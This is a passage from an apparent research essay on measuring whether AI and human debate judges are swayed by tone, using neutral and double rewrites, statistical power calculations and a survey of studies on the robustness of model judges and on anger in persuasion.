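A judge that always picked A, or that ignored the speeches and decided on the question alone, would have a verdict shift of zero in every condition. The last condition in the table checks for such judges. In the ambulance debate, both speakers accept that closing the station would cause two deaths a year and that the screening program would prevent six. If the researcher raises the two deaths to ten in both speeches, closing the station would cause more deaths than the screening program would prevent, so B's own principle of saving the most people now supports A. The original question has no answer key, but a judge that follows the argument should pick A much more often after this change.

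*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents software that runs both kinds of check. Some of its tests make changes that should not matter, such as paraphrasing an answer, lengthening it or adding blank lines. In its label-flip test, a model rewrites an answer to reverse the correct verdict while keeping the topic and structure the same. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about misuse of AI, four model judges gave the expected verdict on 83% of exact duplicates but on only 50% of the label-flipped answers, so they were fairly stable but not very responsive. Most of the tests used only about ten answers, so the percentages are rough.

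*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests of a judge. The first gives it two identical answers, where the right response is a tie, and the second gives it a better and a worse answer. A Qwen model with strict instructions never preferred one of two identical answers in 102 attempts, but it picked the better answer only 59% of the time, with ties counted as failures. With more neutral instructions, the same model still passed the first test and picked the better answer 82% of the time.

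Varying the size of the change also helps. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested a method for detecting changes in a model's behavior. The test used models fine-tuned on medical advice, with the harmful share raised in steps from none to all, so Kaplan could check whether the measured change grew with that share. A researcher could likewise raise the deaths in the ambulance debate from two to four, eight and ten. If the judge's verdicts don't change even at ten, a small verdict shift after a neutral rewrite doesn't show that tone has little effect.

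### Rewriting twice

The tone-keeping paraphrase is one way to cancel the side effects of rewriting. *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator; Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) presents another for reward models, which score a single answer instead of choosing between two debaters. It uses a double rewrite, which makes a text neutral and then restores its tone, so that both of the versions compared have been through the rewriter.

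For an outraged speech, the steps are:

1. A model rewrites the original speech in a neutral tone.
2. The model rewrites that neutral version to make it outraged again, without looking at the original.
3. The judge scores both rewrites.
4. The researcher subtracts the neutral version's score from the restored version's score, and averages this difference over many speeches.

The original's own score does not enter the calculation at all. In symbols, if *y* is the original speech and *R* is the score,

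effect of outrage = average of [*R*(restored(neutral(*y*))) − *R*(neutral(*y*))]

Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, a feature that should have no effect. They added typos only to the reviews that did. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to change how it started, and also corrected the typos without being told to.

One review, with typos in 30% of its words, began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". The reward model gave it −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite began "Great to see some of my favorite stars" and scored −5.6. The score rose because the rewrite also removed the typos, but comparing it with the original would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to start with "It", the text stayed free of typos and the score stayed at −5.6. The double-rewrite estimate, which compares the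 two rewrites, is therefore zero, the correct effect. Across all the reviews, the false effect from single rewrites grew as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

Reber and colleagues proved that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o must be as likely to fix a typo when it adds outrage as when it removes it. The second is that side effects and tone add up separately in the score:

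score = effect of tone and fixed content + effect of side changes

The original's score minus the neutral version's score gives the effect of tone plus the effect of typos that the rewriter fixed. Using the restored version's score instead of the original's gives the effect of tone plus any difference between the effects of the side changes the same rewriter made in each version. Under the first assumption, that difference averages zero.

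Both assumptions are doubtful for debates. He and colleagues found that models remove a feature less cleanly than they add one, so the side effects probably depend on direction. The second rewrite also starts from a text that the rewriter has already changed, so errors may build up, as they did when Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth ran their editing model repeatedly. The effects can't always add up separately, because a winning probability can't go above 100%. Polish that adds 5 percentage points for a debater at 50% can't add 5 for one at 98%. The effects may also interact in subtler ways, for example if readers forgive clumsy grammar in a calm speech but take it as a sign of ranting in an angry one.

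### What a second rewrite cannot restore

The more serious problem is missing content. Suppose the neutral rewrite of A's speech drops the 12-minute delay. The model that restores the tone receives only the neutral version, so it can make the speech angry again but cannot restore the missing detail. In an example from RATE's own data, an answer listed some vegetables and herbs as "popular choices". Asked to make the answer negative, GPT-4o called them "unpopular choices". Asked to make that version positive again, it wrote that they "offer unique and exciting options", which restored the positive tone without the claim that they were popular.

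Small losses like this are common even in good rewrites. *PeerReveal* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written peer reviews, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare 1,810 rewritten reviews with their originals. The model judged 91.2% of the rewrites faithful and found that 99.4% kept the reviewer's stance. Most of the unfaithful ones had dropped a detail, such as a citation.

If both the neutral and the restored version omit the 12-minute delay, the omission cancels out of the double-rewrite estimate. If we compared the neutral version with the original instead, we would wrongly attribute the effect of the omission to tone. But the double-rewrite estimate applies to a weaker speech than the one A gave. Outrage might matter more in that speech, because the judge has fewer reasons to go on, or less, because the speech no longer mentions what A was outraged about.

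The double-rewrite estimate gets worse if the neutral rewrite drops the moral claim. A model that has to make "The city should weigh these concerns" sound outraged will almost certainly invent a condemnation. The restored version then contains a claim that the plan is wrong, which the neutral version lacks, so the estimate attributes the effect of a moral claim to tone. Each rewrite therefore still has to be checked against the list of claims.

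### The ambulance debate in numbers

The following figures are invented. They give the share of verdicts for A when the judge reads each version of A's speech 200 times, with B's speech unchanged.

| Version of A's speech | A wins |
|---|---|
| Original | 70% |
| Tone-keeping paraphrase | 66% |
| Neutral rewrite | 52% |
| Tone restored after the neutral rewrite | 63% |

A loses 70 − 52 = 18 points from the original to the neutral rewrite. It also loses 4 points when the paraphrase keeps the tone, so some of the 18 seems to come from rewording alone. Compared with that paraphrase, the estimated effect of tone is 66 − 52 = 14 points. The double rewrite gives a lower estimate, 63 − 52 = 11 points.

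The last two estimates differ by 3 points because the paraphrase won 66% of the time and the restored version 63%, though both are outraged and both have been through the rewriter. The neutral rewrite may have lost a fact worth 3 points. With that fact, the neutral version would have won 55% of the time, and the effect of tone would be 66 − 55 = 11 points, as the double rewrite suggests. Alternatively, the restored speech may be milder than the original, in which case 11 is too low. The second rewrite may also have added errors. Rereading the versions can help decide between these explanations, but with 200 verdicts each, a 3-point gap may easily be chance.

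Chance affects the main estimate too. If the verdicts are independent, the 95% interval around the 14 points is

±1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34/200 + 0.52 × 0.48/200) ≈ ±9.5 points

so the effect of tone could plausibly be anything from 4.5 to 23.5 points. With these figures, a single reading of the original and a single reading of the neutral rewrite would disagree 49% of the time. Two readings of the original would already disagree 42% of the time. Anyone who relied on one verdict per version would hardly notice the rewrite.

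The interval also leaves out differences between rewrites. Even if one neutral rewrite gets 200 verdicts, another rewrite of the same speech might do better or worse, so it is safer to make several of each version. In two of three sets of test questions, Kaplan asked each question in six different wordings and treated the question, not the wording, as the unit of analysis, because answers to paraphrases of one question tend to agree. Verdicts on the same text may also tend to agree, which would widen the interval. If the researcher spreads the 200 verdicts per version over ten neutral rewrites and ten paraphrases, and verdicts on the same text have a correlation of 0.05, the interval widens from ±9.5 to about ±13 points.

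### Detectable and large enough to matter

With enough verdicts, a researcher can detect a shift of half a point, even though that is too small to justify penalizing a debater. Amirshahi and colleagues therefore ran two tests on each of their 29 metrics. The first checked whether rewriting changed the scores at all. The second, an equivalence test, checked whether the average change was small enough to ignore, which they defined as less than 0.2 standard deviations of the changes in score. Six metrics passed the equivalence test, the same six that showed no significant change in the first test. They mostly measured concrete things, such as the number of actionable suggestions in a review.

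The threshold produced some odd results. The metric for a review's relevance to the paper rose by an average of only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 5, but it failed the equivalence test because its scores changed so consistently that its threshold was also 0.012. Amirshahi and colleagues warn that their classification depends on the choice of threshold. The data also contain several rewrites of each review, which makes the results for individual metrics less certain than the overall pattern.

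For debates, a limit in percentage points of winning probability would be easier to defend. Suppose the designer decides in advance that shifts below 5 points don't matter. The interval from 4.5 to 23.5 excludes zero, so A's tone has a detectable effect, but that effect could still be slightly below 5 points.

The reverse mistake is to conclude that there was no shift because none was detected. If a calm debater wins 50% of 200 verdicts with each version, the result is still consistent with a true shift of almost 10 points in either direction. To have an 80% chance of showing that a debater with no true shift is within the 5-point limit, the researcher would need roughly 1,700 verdicts per version, which is affordable with a model judge.

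### Human judges

Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a person can't completely forget their earlier thoughts, whereas a language model can answer again with no memory of the first time. Someone who read A's furious speech yesterday will remember the two deaths, the anger and their own verdict when they read the neutral version today. Each version therefore needs its own randomly assigned group of people. In the studies by Carro and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, each person judged only one debate.

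A researcher who shows the original and the rewrite to separate groups can measure a verdict shift but not a flip rate, because nobody judges both versions. If the outrage in the original wins over some people and repels equally many others, the two groups will have the same totals. Asking people beforehand which side they lean toward would reveal some of these offsetting changes, since the researcher could then compare the shift among A's supporters with the shift among B's.

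The bigger difficulty is the number of people. A standard approximation, of the kind that the software library *evalci* (2026) uses to plan comparisons of language models, gives the size of each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two winning probabilities, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For the 14-point effect in the example, the formula gives about 190 people per group. Real effects may well be smaller. The rhetorical tactics that Liu and colleagues tested moved human verdicts by 8.6 points on average. For a 9-point shift, from 54.5% to 45.5%, the formula gives about 480 people per group, or roughly 500 after allowing for a few unusable responses.

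Liu and colleagues paid each judge $4.50 for about 15 minutes. At that rate, two groups of 500 judges would cost $4,500 and take 250 hours of judging, for one comparison in one debate. Adding the original and restored versions would double both figures. Doing this for each of the thousands of debates in a training run would be impractical.

The same 1,000 people could instead judge 100 debates by the same debater. For each debate, five would read the paraphrase and five the neutral rewrite. Five verdicts per version are far too few to tell whether outrage decided a particular debate, but the verdicts from all 100 debates can together show whether this debater tends to win through outrage. The choice of debates then also adds error. Wang separates the noise in repeated answers to one question from the noise in the choice of questions, and more answers to the same questions reduce only the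 first kind. If the effect of tone varied between debates with a standard deviation of 15 points, that variation alone would give a standard error of nearly 5 points with 10 debates, however many people read them, and 1.5 points with 100.

Model judges make this kind of test much easier, because one judge can decide every debate in both versions many times. The researcher can then compare the versions debate by debate, so differences in how strong A's case is don't affect the comparison. Wang gives an example with 164 programming problems, where comparing two models problem by problem and averaging over repeated answers reduces the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. The test still needs enough debates, however. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that a common shortcut for adapting standard sample-size formulas to paired data gave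 half the number of cases needed with three of the five tools the paper examined.

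## How model judges respond to changed wording

The test is useful only if changing an argument's tone changes a judge's verdicts more than having the judge reread the same text does. For model judges, the closest evidence comes from studies of moral dilemmas, institutional decisions and factual questions. The measured effects range from almost no change to a reversal of most verdicts.

### Everyday moral dilemmas

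In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways without changing the conflict. Four other models then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict.

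Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather. Persuasive cues added a remark about blame, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Point-of-view rewrites either retold the story in the third person or kept the first person and dropped the forum's jargon. The table shows how often each kind of rewrite changed the judge's usual verdict. Its last column shows the share of original posts for which three readings did not all produce the same verdict.

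| Judge | Surface edits | Persuasive cues | Point of view | Three readings not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits had no more effect than rereading. That seems right for DeepSeek V3 but doubtful for GPT-4.1. When three readings split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the rate at which two readings disagree is about two-thirds of the figure in the last column. For GPT-4.1 that rate is under 3%, well below the 7.3% for surface edits.

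The point-of-view rewrites clearly affected all four judges, but the results are a poor guide to the effect of tone alone. The third-person version, which flipped 27.3% of verdicts, is the study's closest equivalent to a neutral rewrite because it removes the narrator's voice. But the first-person version kept that voice and still flipped 21.3%, so most of the effect may come from rewording the whole post or from losing the forum's conventions. The judges also received prompts tailored to each format, which may have caused some flips. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also acknowledge that even a careful change of perspective can alter how responsible someone seems.

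Some of the persuasive cues backfired. In one post, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. Three of the four judges blamed no one, but three blamed him when the rewrite replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Over the whole set, self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) similarly describes how defendants' emotional statements could help or hurt them with jurors simulated by language models. Outrage could likewise help a debater in one debate and hurt them in another.

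### Why close cases flip

Verdicts that blamed no one flipped in 54.0% of cases, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other party. Flips were also more likely on dilemmas where the judge gave inconsistent verdicts on the original post. The predicted flip rate was 15 to 25%, depending on the model, when the judge nearly always repeated its verdict, and 35 to 55% when its verdicts varied a good deal.

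A simple model explains the pattern. If *p* is the probability that the judge picks debater A, a change of wording might add a fixed amount *d* to the log-odds:

log[*p*′/(1 − *p*′)] = log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] + *d*

With *d* = 0.5, a judge that picked A 50% of the time moves to 62%. The same *d* moves a judge that already picked A 95% of the time only to 97%.

*Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) found something similar in decisions about who should receive medical care. Information about race switched GPT-5-mini's choice to the other person in 61% of cases when the wording was neutral and 92% when it was moralized. The change of wording had smaller effects on three other models, which already responded less to such information.

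A question of value that is worth debating usually has good arguments on both sides, so the judge's probability *p* of picking a given side will often be near 50%. Two readings of the same debate also disagree most often there, half the time when *p* is 50% compared with less than 10% of the time when *p* is 95%. With one verdict per version, noise would therefore hide the effect of tone in the debates where that effect is largest.

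With many verdicts per version, though, changes are easier to detect in close debates. The sample-size formula used earlier for human judges gives about 250 verdicts per version to detect the move from 50% to 62%, and about 1,700 to detect the move from 95% to 97%.

### Changes in the judging procedure

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied how they asked for the verdict on 100 unchanged posts. Asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. When the judges received only the post and could answer freely, 55.0% of verdicts changed.

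They conclude that the procedure matters more than any change to the story. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The procedure test used equal numbers of posts from the four verdict categories, whereas 55.6% of posts in the full set had the most stable verdict, that the other party was at fault. In the free-form condition, another model had to infer each verdict from general advice, and 21% of the answers contained no verdict. The two smaller changes to the procedure had about the same effect as changing the point of view.

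Even so, an effect of that size could easily hide the effect of tone if the judge's instructions varied between versions. The judge should also see each version in a separate conversation. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, information that someone was a caregiver moved GPT-5-mini's choices by 81 percentage points when the model judged cases as a pair, but by 2.5 points when it judged them independently. DeepSeek V4 Flash did not show this drop.

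### Decisions with explicit rules

In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) found that emotional stories had almost no effect on models' decisions. In one of the experiment's nine cases, an applicant wants to refinance a mortgage. The lender requires a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672, so the correct decision is to refuse. One version of the file adds a vivid story of housing insecurity and personal danger. The control version instead adds a passage of the same length, to within 10%, on an unrelated topic such as a botanical garden. Without that control, a change in the decision might be due to the added length rather than the emotion.

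Eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged cases of this kind in lending, emergency triage and grade appeals. The emotional story changed the rate of favorable decisions by 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.4. Chun and Elkins also express the effect as Cohen's *h*, which measures the gap between two proportions:

*h* = |2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂|

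Their value was 0.003, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.15 percentage points near 50%. They cite values of 0.3 to 0.8 for people, or roughly 15 to 39 points, but these come from other experiments, and no people judged the nine cases.

Chun and Elkins also changed a decisive fact, for example by raising the applicant's score from 672 to 700, which should turn a refusal into an approval. The models passed this check 82.2% of the time, so they did respond to evidence. They passed it 97 to 100% of the time in lending and triage, and most of the failures came from two grade appeals that depended on whether a student's documents were good enough.

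The instructions told the models that personal stories were inadmissible. When Chun and Elkins removed that rule and placed the story among the facts of the case, the shift was still only 2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 5.8, so the rule does not seem to explain the result. They kept the threshold, however. A score of 672 is below 680 whatever the applicant's story, so the judge starts very close to 0% or 100%, where a moderate influence barely changes the percentage.

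Three additional cases had no clear answer, which makes them more like debates about values. Their average shift was 2.3 points, again not distinguishable from zero. In one case, the judge had to decide whether a student had made "substantial progress". The emotional story raised the share of favorable decisions there by 8.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 17.9, which is too wide to establish an effect or to rule one out.

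A designer could try to make value debates more like mortgage applications by giving the judge explicit criteria. In the ambulance debate, a rule to choose whatever saves the most lives would probably make the verdict very stable, but it would also decide the debate for B before either side had spoken.

### Emotions that carry information

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, inserted emotions into short descriptions of an action, such as cutting a teenage daughter off from the internet. Seven models rated how acceptable the action was on a scale from 1 to 7. Across 4,678 situations that people tend to disagree about, a positive emotion raised Qwen-3-8B's ratings by an average of 1.21 points and a negative one lowered them by 1.15. GPT-5.1's ratings changed much less, rising by 0.12 with a positive emotion and falling by 0.24 with a negative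 one.

They also report reversals of up to 20% on a second set of claims about what people deserve. The claims come in groups of four, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, someone can reasonably expect their boyfriend to take them to dinner because it is their anniversary, but not because they cheated on him. In 20% of the groups, a negative emotion led Llama-3.1-8B, the worst performer, to rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones on average. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, this happened in 3 or 4% of the groups.

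However, the inserted emotions changed the meaning of the situations as well as their tone. One template began "Out of", followed by the emotion, which gives the action a motive. Cutting off a daughter's internet out of fear is morally different from doing it out of anger. Remorse raised the models' ratings although it is a negative emotion, probably because it implies that the narrator recognizes a wrong. When four people rated 100 of the situations, their average rating rose slightly, from 3.82 to 4.02 with positive emotions and 4.07 with negative ones. Saim and Jiang suggest that people may have seen negative emotions as partly excusing the action.

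In a debate, the outrage comes from the speaker rather than the person whose action is in question, so it carries less information of this kind. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how much judges would respond to a speaker's tone.

*Framing Matters* (2026) comes closer to separating tone from content, because it compared each change of framing with a paraphrase that kept the framing and changed only the words. More vivid narration flipped no more decisions than the paraphrase did, but narration that emphasized a particular value flipped 21 percentage points more. Both results held across six model families. If debates work the same way, emphasizing a particular value may sway a judge more than vivid language does.

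### Tests of newer judges

Recent models' decisions are fairly steady when only the wording changes. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro decided clinical cases in which values conflicted. Paraphrasing the description of a value changed fewer than 9% of decisions on average, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3% that changed when the cases were repeated unchanged. Many more decisions changed when the rewrite reversed the value.

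Two tests from late 2026 used CALM, a benchmark of biases in model judges, to measure the effect of emotional tone. CALM includes mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer and more coherent than the other. GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten the answers in various emotional tones. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) found that judges including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 kept only 9 to 42% of their verdicts when the better answer was made angry, fearful or sad. GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 also checked whether each rewrite had the same substance as its original, and the results hardly changed when Subramanian kept only the rewrites that both models accepted.

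In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran the test on seven language models and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. After subtracting the share of verdicts that changed on simple repetition, they found that tone still affected all eight decision models and the language models of 2026. An emotional rewrite of the better answer lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

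These effects are far larger than those in the mortgage case, perhaps because of the task. Both answers were correct, so the judge had little to compare except presentation. A judge choosing the clearer answer can reasonably mark down a fearful solution to an arithmetic problem. Lukassen and colleagues warn that the rewrites may have made the answers less clear as well as more emotional, and a check of their substance would not detect the loss of clarity. Some rewrites changed nearly every language-model judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which is another reason to make several neutral versions of each speech.

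The judges in these tests were less likely to favor the emotional answer. If they treated debate speeches the same way, rewriting an outraged speech in a neutral style would raise the debater's chance of winning. But anger is more fitting in a moral argument than in a mathematical solution, so it could help a debater instead.

### Negation

The wording of the question can also change a model's moral verdict. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, such as whether a hospital may override a patient's refusal of treatment. One prompt said the people involved should take the action, another said they should not, and the model had to agree or disagree. Agreeing with "should" and disagreeing with "should not" both counted as support for the action.

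Four small models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, supported the action 24% of the time when the prompt used "should" and 77% of the time when it used "should not". Commercial models' verdicts also changed, but mostly by less. Agreement between models fell from 73% to 59% when the prompt contained the negation.

Part of the swing comes from how the answers are counted. When a model disagrees with "they should not", its answer may mean only that the action is permissible, or it may be avoiding the question. People who read a sample of the full responses found that the agree-or-disagree labels overcounted genuine endorsement by 38%. In 13% of the responses, the reasoning contradicted the stated decision.

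*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) also suggests that some of these flips are errors in stating the answer. The researchers read a judgment directly from the model's internal activity and compared its accuracy with that of the stated verdict. With negated questions and reversed answer labels, accuracy fell by 0.127 for the stated verdict but only 0.024 for the internal judgment, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

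A debate judge chooses between A and B, which avoids the problems with asking a model to agree or disagree. But a rewriter can still add a negation by accident. A's original speech about the ambulance station called the plan a disgrace, and the neutral version began "The city should not adopt this plan". "The city should reject this plan" makes the same claim without "not". Elkins and Chun tested negated questions rather than negated arguments, so the risk in a speech is unknown. Rewriters can easily avoid it, though.

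### Formatting and reasoning first

A rewriter might also change the formatting without being asked. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. On 30 of these pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Four of the judges preferred it 73 to 97% of the time, while the fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the human rate at 53%. The human figure is rough because it comes from only two people, but the gap is wide for most of the judges. If a rewriter turned an angry speech into a list, the verdict might change because of the list. All versions should therefore have the same formatting.

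Soumik also compared several remedies, including making the judge reason step by step before giving a verdict. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for formatting in Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though both still had a strong one. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal, it raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the human labels from 74.0% to 87.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement stayed at 83.5%.

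The benefit is harder to establish for moral verdicts. Asking for an explanation first changed many verdicts in the Reddit dilemmas, but without an answer key nobody can say whether it improved them. Four reasoning models also changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the procedure changed. Thinking makes less difference to some newer models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, a 2026 comparison of five model families, found that thinking changed 1% of majority verdicts for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5 and 9% for Qwen3.5. For the test of tone, whether the judge reasons at all matters less than whether it reasons in the same way about every version.

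### Which judges and debates would give a readable signal

Small models are poor candidates for this test. Their verdicts change a great deal, but negation and single emotion words also change them, so a shift after a neutral rewrite would be hard to interpret. Stronger language models are steady enough to test. When Lukassen and colleagues sent the same prompt twice, the 2026 models repeated 97 to 99.6% of their verdicts on factual questions and 91 to 98% on a wider range of requests. They would probably repeat fewer verdicts in close debates about values.

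The measurement could take far fewer runs with typed decision models, which return a probability of picking A each time. A language model has to judge a debate many times before anyone can estimate that probability. For the typical decision model in the study by Lukassen and colleagues, the probability moved by only 0.003 when they repeated the prompt, so even a 5-percentage-point shift would stand out. For one of the eight models, Solar Decide, it moved by about 0.10, which would hide such a shift. All eight also changed some verdicts when the answers swapped places, so they too need to be tested in both orders.

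A judge can give consistent verdicts and still be swayed by framing. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained to argue consistently about moral questions. After training, its answers changed less when the options were reordered, but the rate at which it accepted the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%.

A researcher would learn little about tone from debates decided by a clear rule and the most from close ones, provided that the judge reads each version many times. But picking the close debates by looking only at the original speeches would be a mistake. In most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, decision models reversed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Emotional tone was an exception and reversed even confident verdicts. A debate that A wins 95% of the time might therefore be close to even without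 A's outrage, and a researcher who had excluded it as too lopsided would miss that effect.

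## How human judges respond to tone and rhetoric

An angry speech can win people over or put them off, and there is some evidence of both. The experiment closest to the proposed test comes from Chen and Eger's *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025). They used GPT-4o to make arguments more or less emotional, then checked whether people changed their minds about which of two arguments was more convincing.

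### Changing the emotion of an argument

Chen and Eger collected 250 cases from five sources. Three were sets of parliamentary debates, one British set on bills about families and animals, and one British and one German set on war and migration. The other two were an English debate website and a set of German arguments about factual statements. Each case began with two arguments for the same side of a question, one chosen as emotional and the other as plain. GPT-4o wrote a calmer version of the emotional argument and a more emotional version of the plain one. Five people then judged which argument was more convincing, or whether both were equally convincing, in four pairs: the two originals, the two rewrites, and each rewrite with the other argument's original.

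Chen and Eger had people compare an argument with a rival that had different content, rather than with its own rewrite. An argument and its rewrite would have had much the same content, so someone who believes that arguments ought to be unemotional might have picked the calmer one on principle. A rival with different content gives people something besides tone to judge, and a change in the ranking when an argument is rewritten can then reveal an effect of tone. In an AI debate, the opponent's speech is the rival. But Chen and Eger's two arguments supported the same side, so people's own opinions on the question probably affected their choices less than a debate judge's opinions would.

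Between 54% and 62% of judgments, depending on the source, stayed the same when the emotion changed. It is unclear how many of the others changed because of emotion, since nobody judged the same pair twice and the study therefore didn't measure how often people change their answers when the pair stays the same. The judgments were certainly noisy, as all five people gave the same answer for only 10% of the pairs.

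The direction of the changes is more informative. If the changes were all noise, extra emotion would seem to help an argument about as often as it hurt. This was the pattern for arguments from the debate website, where emotion helped and hurt in about 18% of judgments each. In the parliamentary debates, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by an average of 8 percentage points. With the German arguments about factual statements, it hurt in 30% of judgments and helped in 14%.

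### Why the sources differed

Chen and Eger suggest that factual topics call for evidence, so emotion adds little or gets in the way. One of the German statements was that sharks can get cancer. GPT-4o's emotional version called sharks majestic and often misunderstood, and called the thought of their illness deeply disturbing, which is not evidence that they get cancer. In parliament, by contrast, emotional appeals are a normal way to argue.

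Lost content may also explain some of the changes. The emotional version of the shark argument left out the original's best evidence, that scientists had already found cancer in sharks. In Chen and Eger's example of emotion helping, a British politician mentioned "millions in donations" to a Ukrainian association, but the calmer version mentioned only "financial contributions". GPT-4o was instructed to keep the topic, stance, style and length, but was not explicitly told to keep the evidence.

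A rewrite could lose a persuasive detail and still score well for preserved content, because a 4 out of 5 meant that the claims were the same and minor details differed. The average rating of 4.5 across 50 rewrites therefore doesn't rule out such losses.

The German result also mostly shows the effect of adding emotion, whereas a neutral rewrite removes it. Each version has an emotion score between −1 and 1, based on people's comparisons. GPT-4o raised the score of the plain factual arguments from 0.08 to 0.76, but lowered that of the supposedly emotional ones only from −0.38 to −0.46. In the German parliamentary debates, it lowered the score of the emotional arguments from 0.32 to −0.38, so those results are a better guide to what happens when a rewriter calms an emotional speech.

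### Anger in particular

Chen and Eger measured the overall strength of emotion, so their results combine anger with sympathy, fear and joy. The most relevant evidence on anger comes from *Fret not thyself* (Van't Riet, Schaap and Kleemans, 2017), which reports four experiments with 406 Dutch students. The students read an invented news article in which someone objected to a decision or a policy. For example, the speaker in the angry version was "furious" and called the decision "an outrage", while the speaker in the calm version was "not in agreement" and called it "unwise". Both versions gave the same supporting arguments. The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

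| Topic | Agreement, angry | Agreement, calm | Appropriateness, angry | Appropriateness, calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canceling a quiz show | 4.99 | 5.25 | 4.32 | 5.82 |
| Canceling a quiz show, repeated | 4.82 | 5.11 | 4.98 | 5.39 |
| University policy | 4.65 | 4.84 | 4.36 | 4.93 |
| A trade agreement | 3.71 | 3.49 | 4.52 | 5.16 |

Students found the angry speaker less appropriate in all four experiments, and less likable and competent in the quiz-show experiments. None of the differences in agreement was statistically significant, but the experiments were small. Pooling their results gives an effect on agreement of about −0.1 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.32 to 0.13. For a judge who would otherwise be evenly split, that interval corresponds to a change of between −13 and +5 percentage points in the chance of agreeing with the angry speaker.

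Van’t Riet and colleagues describe two ways a speaker's anger can influence an audience. People may infer that something is seriously wrong, which helps the speaker, or they may come to dislike the speaker. The second reaction is more likely when the anger seems out of place. In three of the experiments, students who found the speaker less appropriate also agreed less, though this is only a correlation. Van’t Riet and colleagues suggest that anger may seem more fitting when someone has deliberately done harm. The end of a quiz show is a poor topic for testing that, and debates about values will often include accusations of deliberate harm.

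A broader review, *Meta-analysis of anger and persuasion* (Walter, Tukachinsky and colleagues, 2018), found that anger had positive effects when the arguments were strong, the anger was relevant to the issue, and the message told people that they could do something about it. The strength of the arguments mattered much only at lower levels of anger. If the same is true of debates, intense outrage would most help the debater with the weaker case, which a sensitivity penalty should discourage.

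In other studies, disapproval of the speaker is a much more consistent finding than any change of opinion. *The advantages and disadvantages of interpersonal anger* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) combined 67 papers with 15,462 participants and found that people conceded more to someone who was angry with them, but rated that person as less able. A debate judge's position differs because the debater's anger is not aimed at the judge, who has nothing to concede. *Harnessing anger to persuade* (2025) reports that messages meant to provoke anger made opponents angry at the source but also strengthened their intentions to act. Brady and Van Bavel (2025) found that people saw partisans who shared moral-emotional messages as less open-minded.

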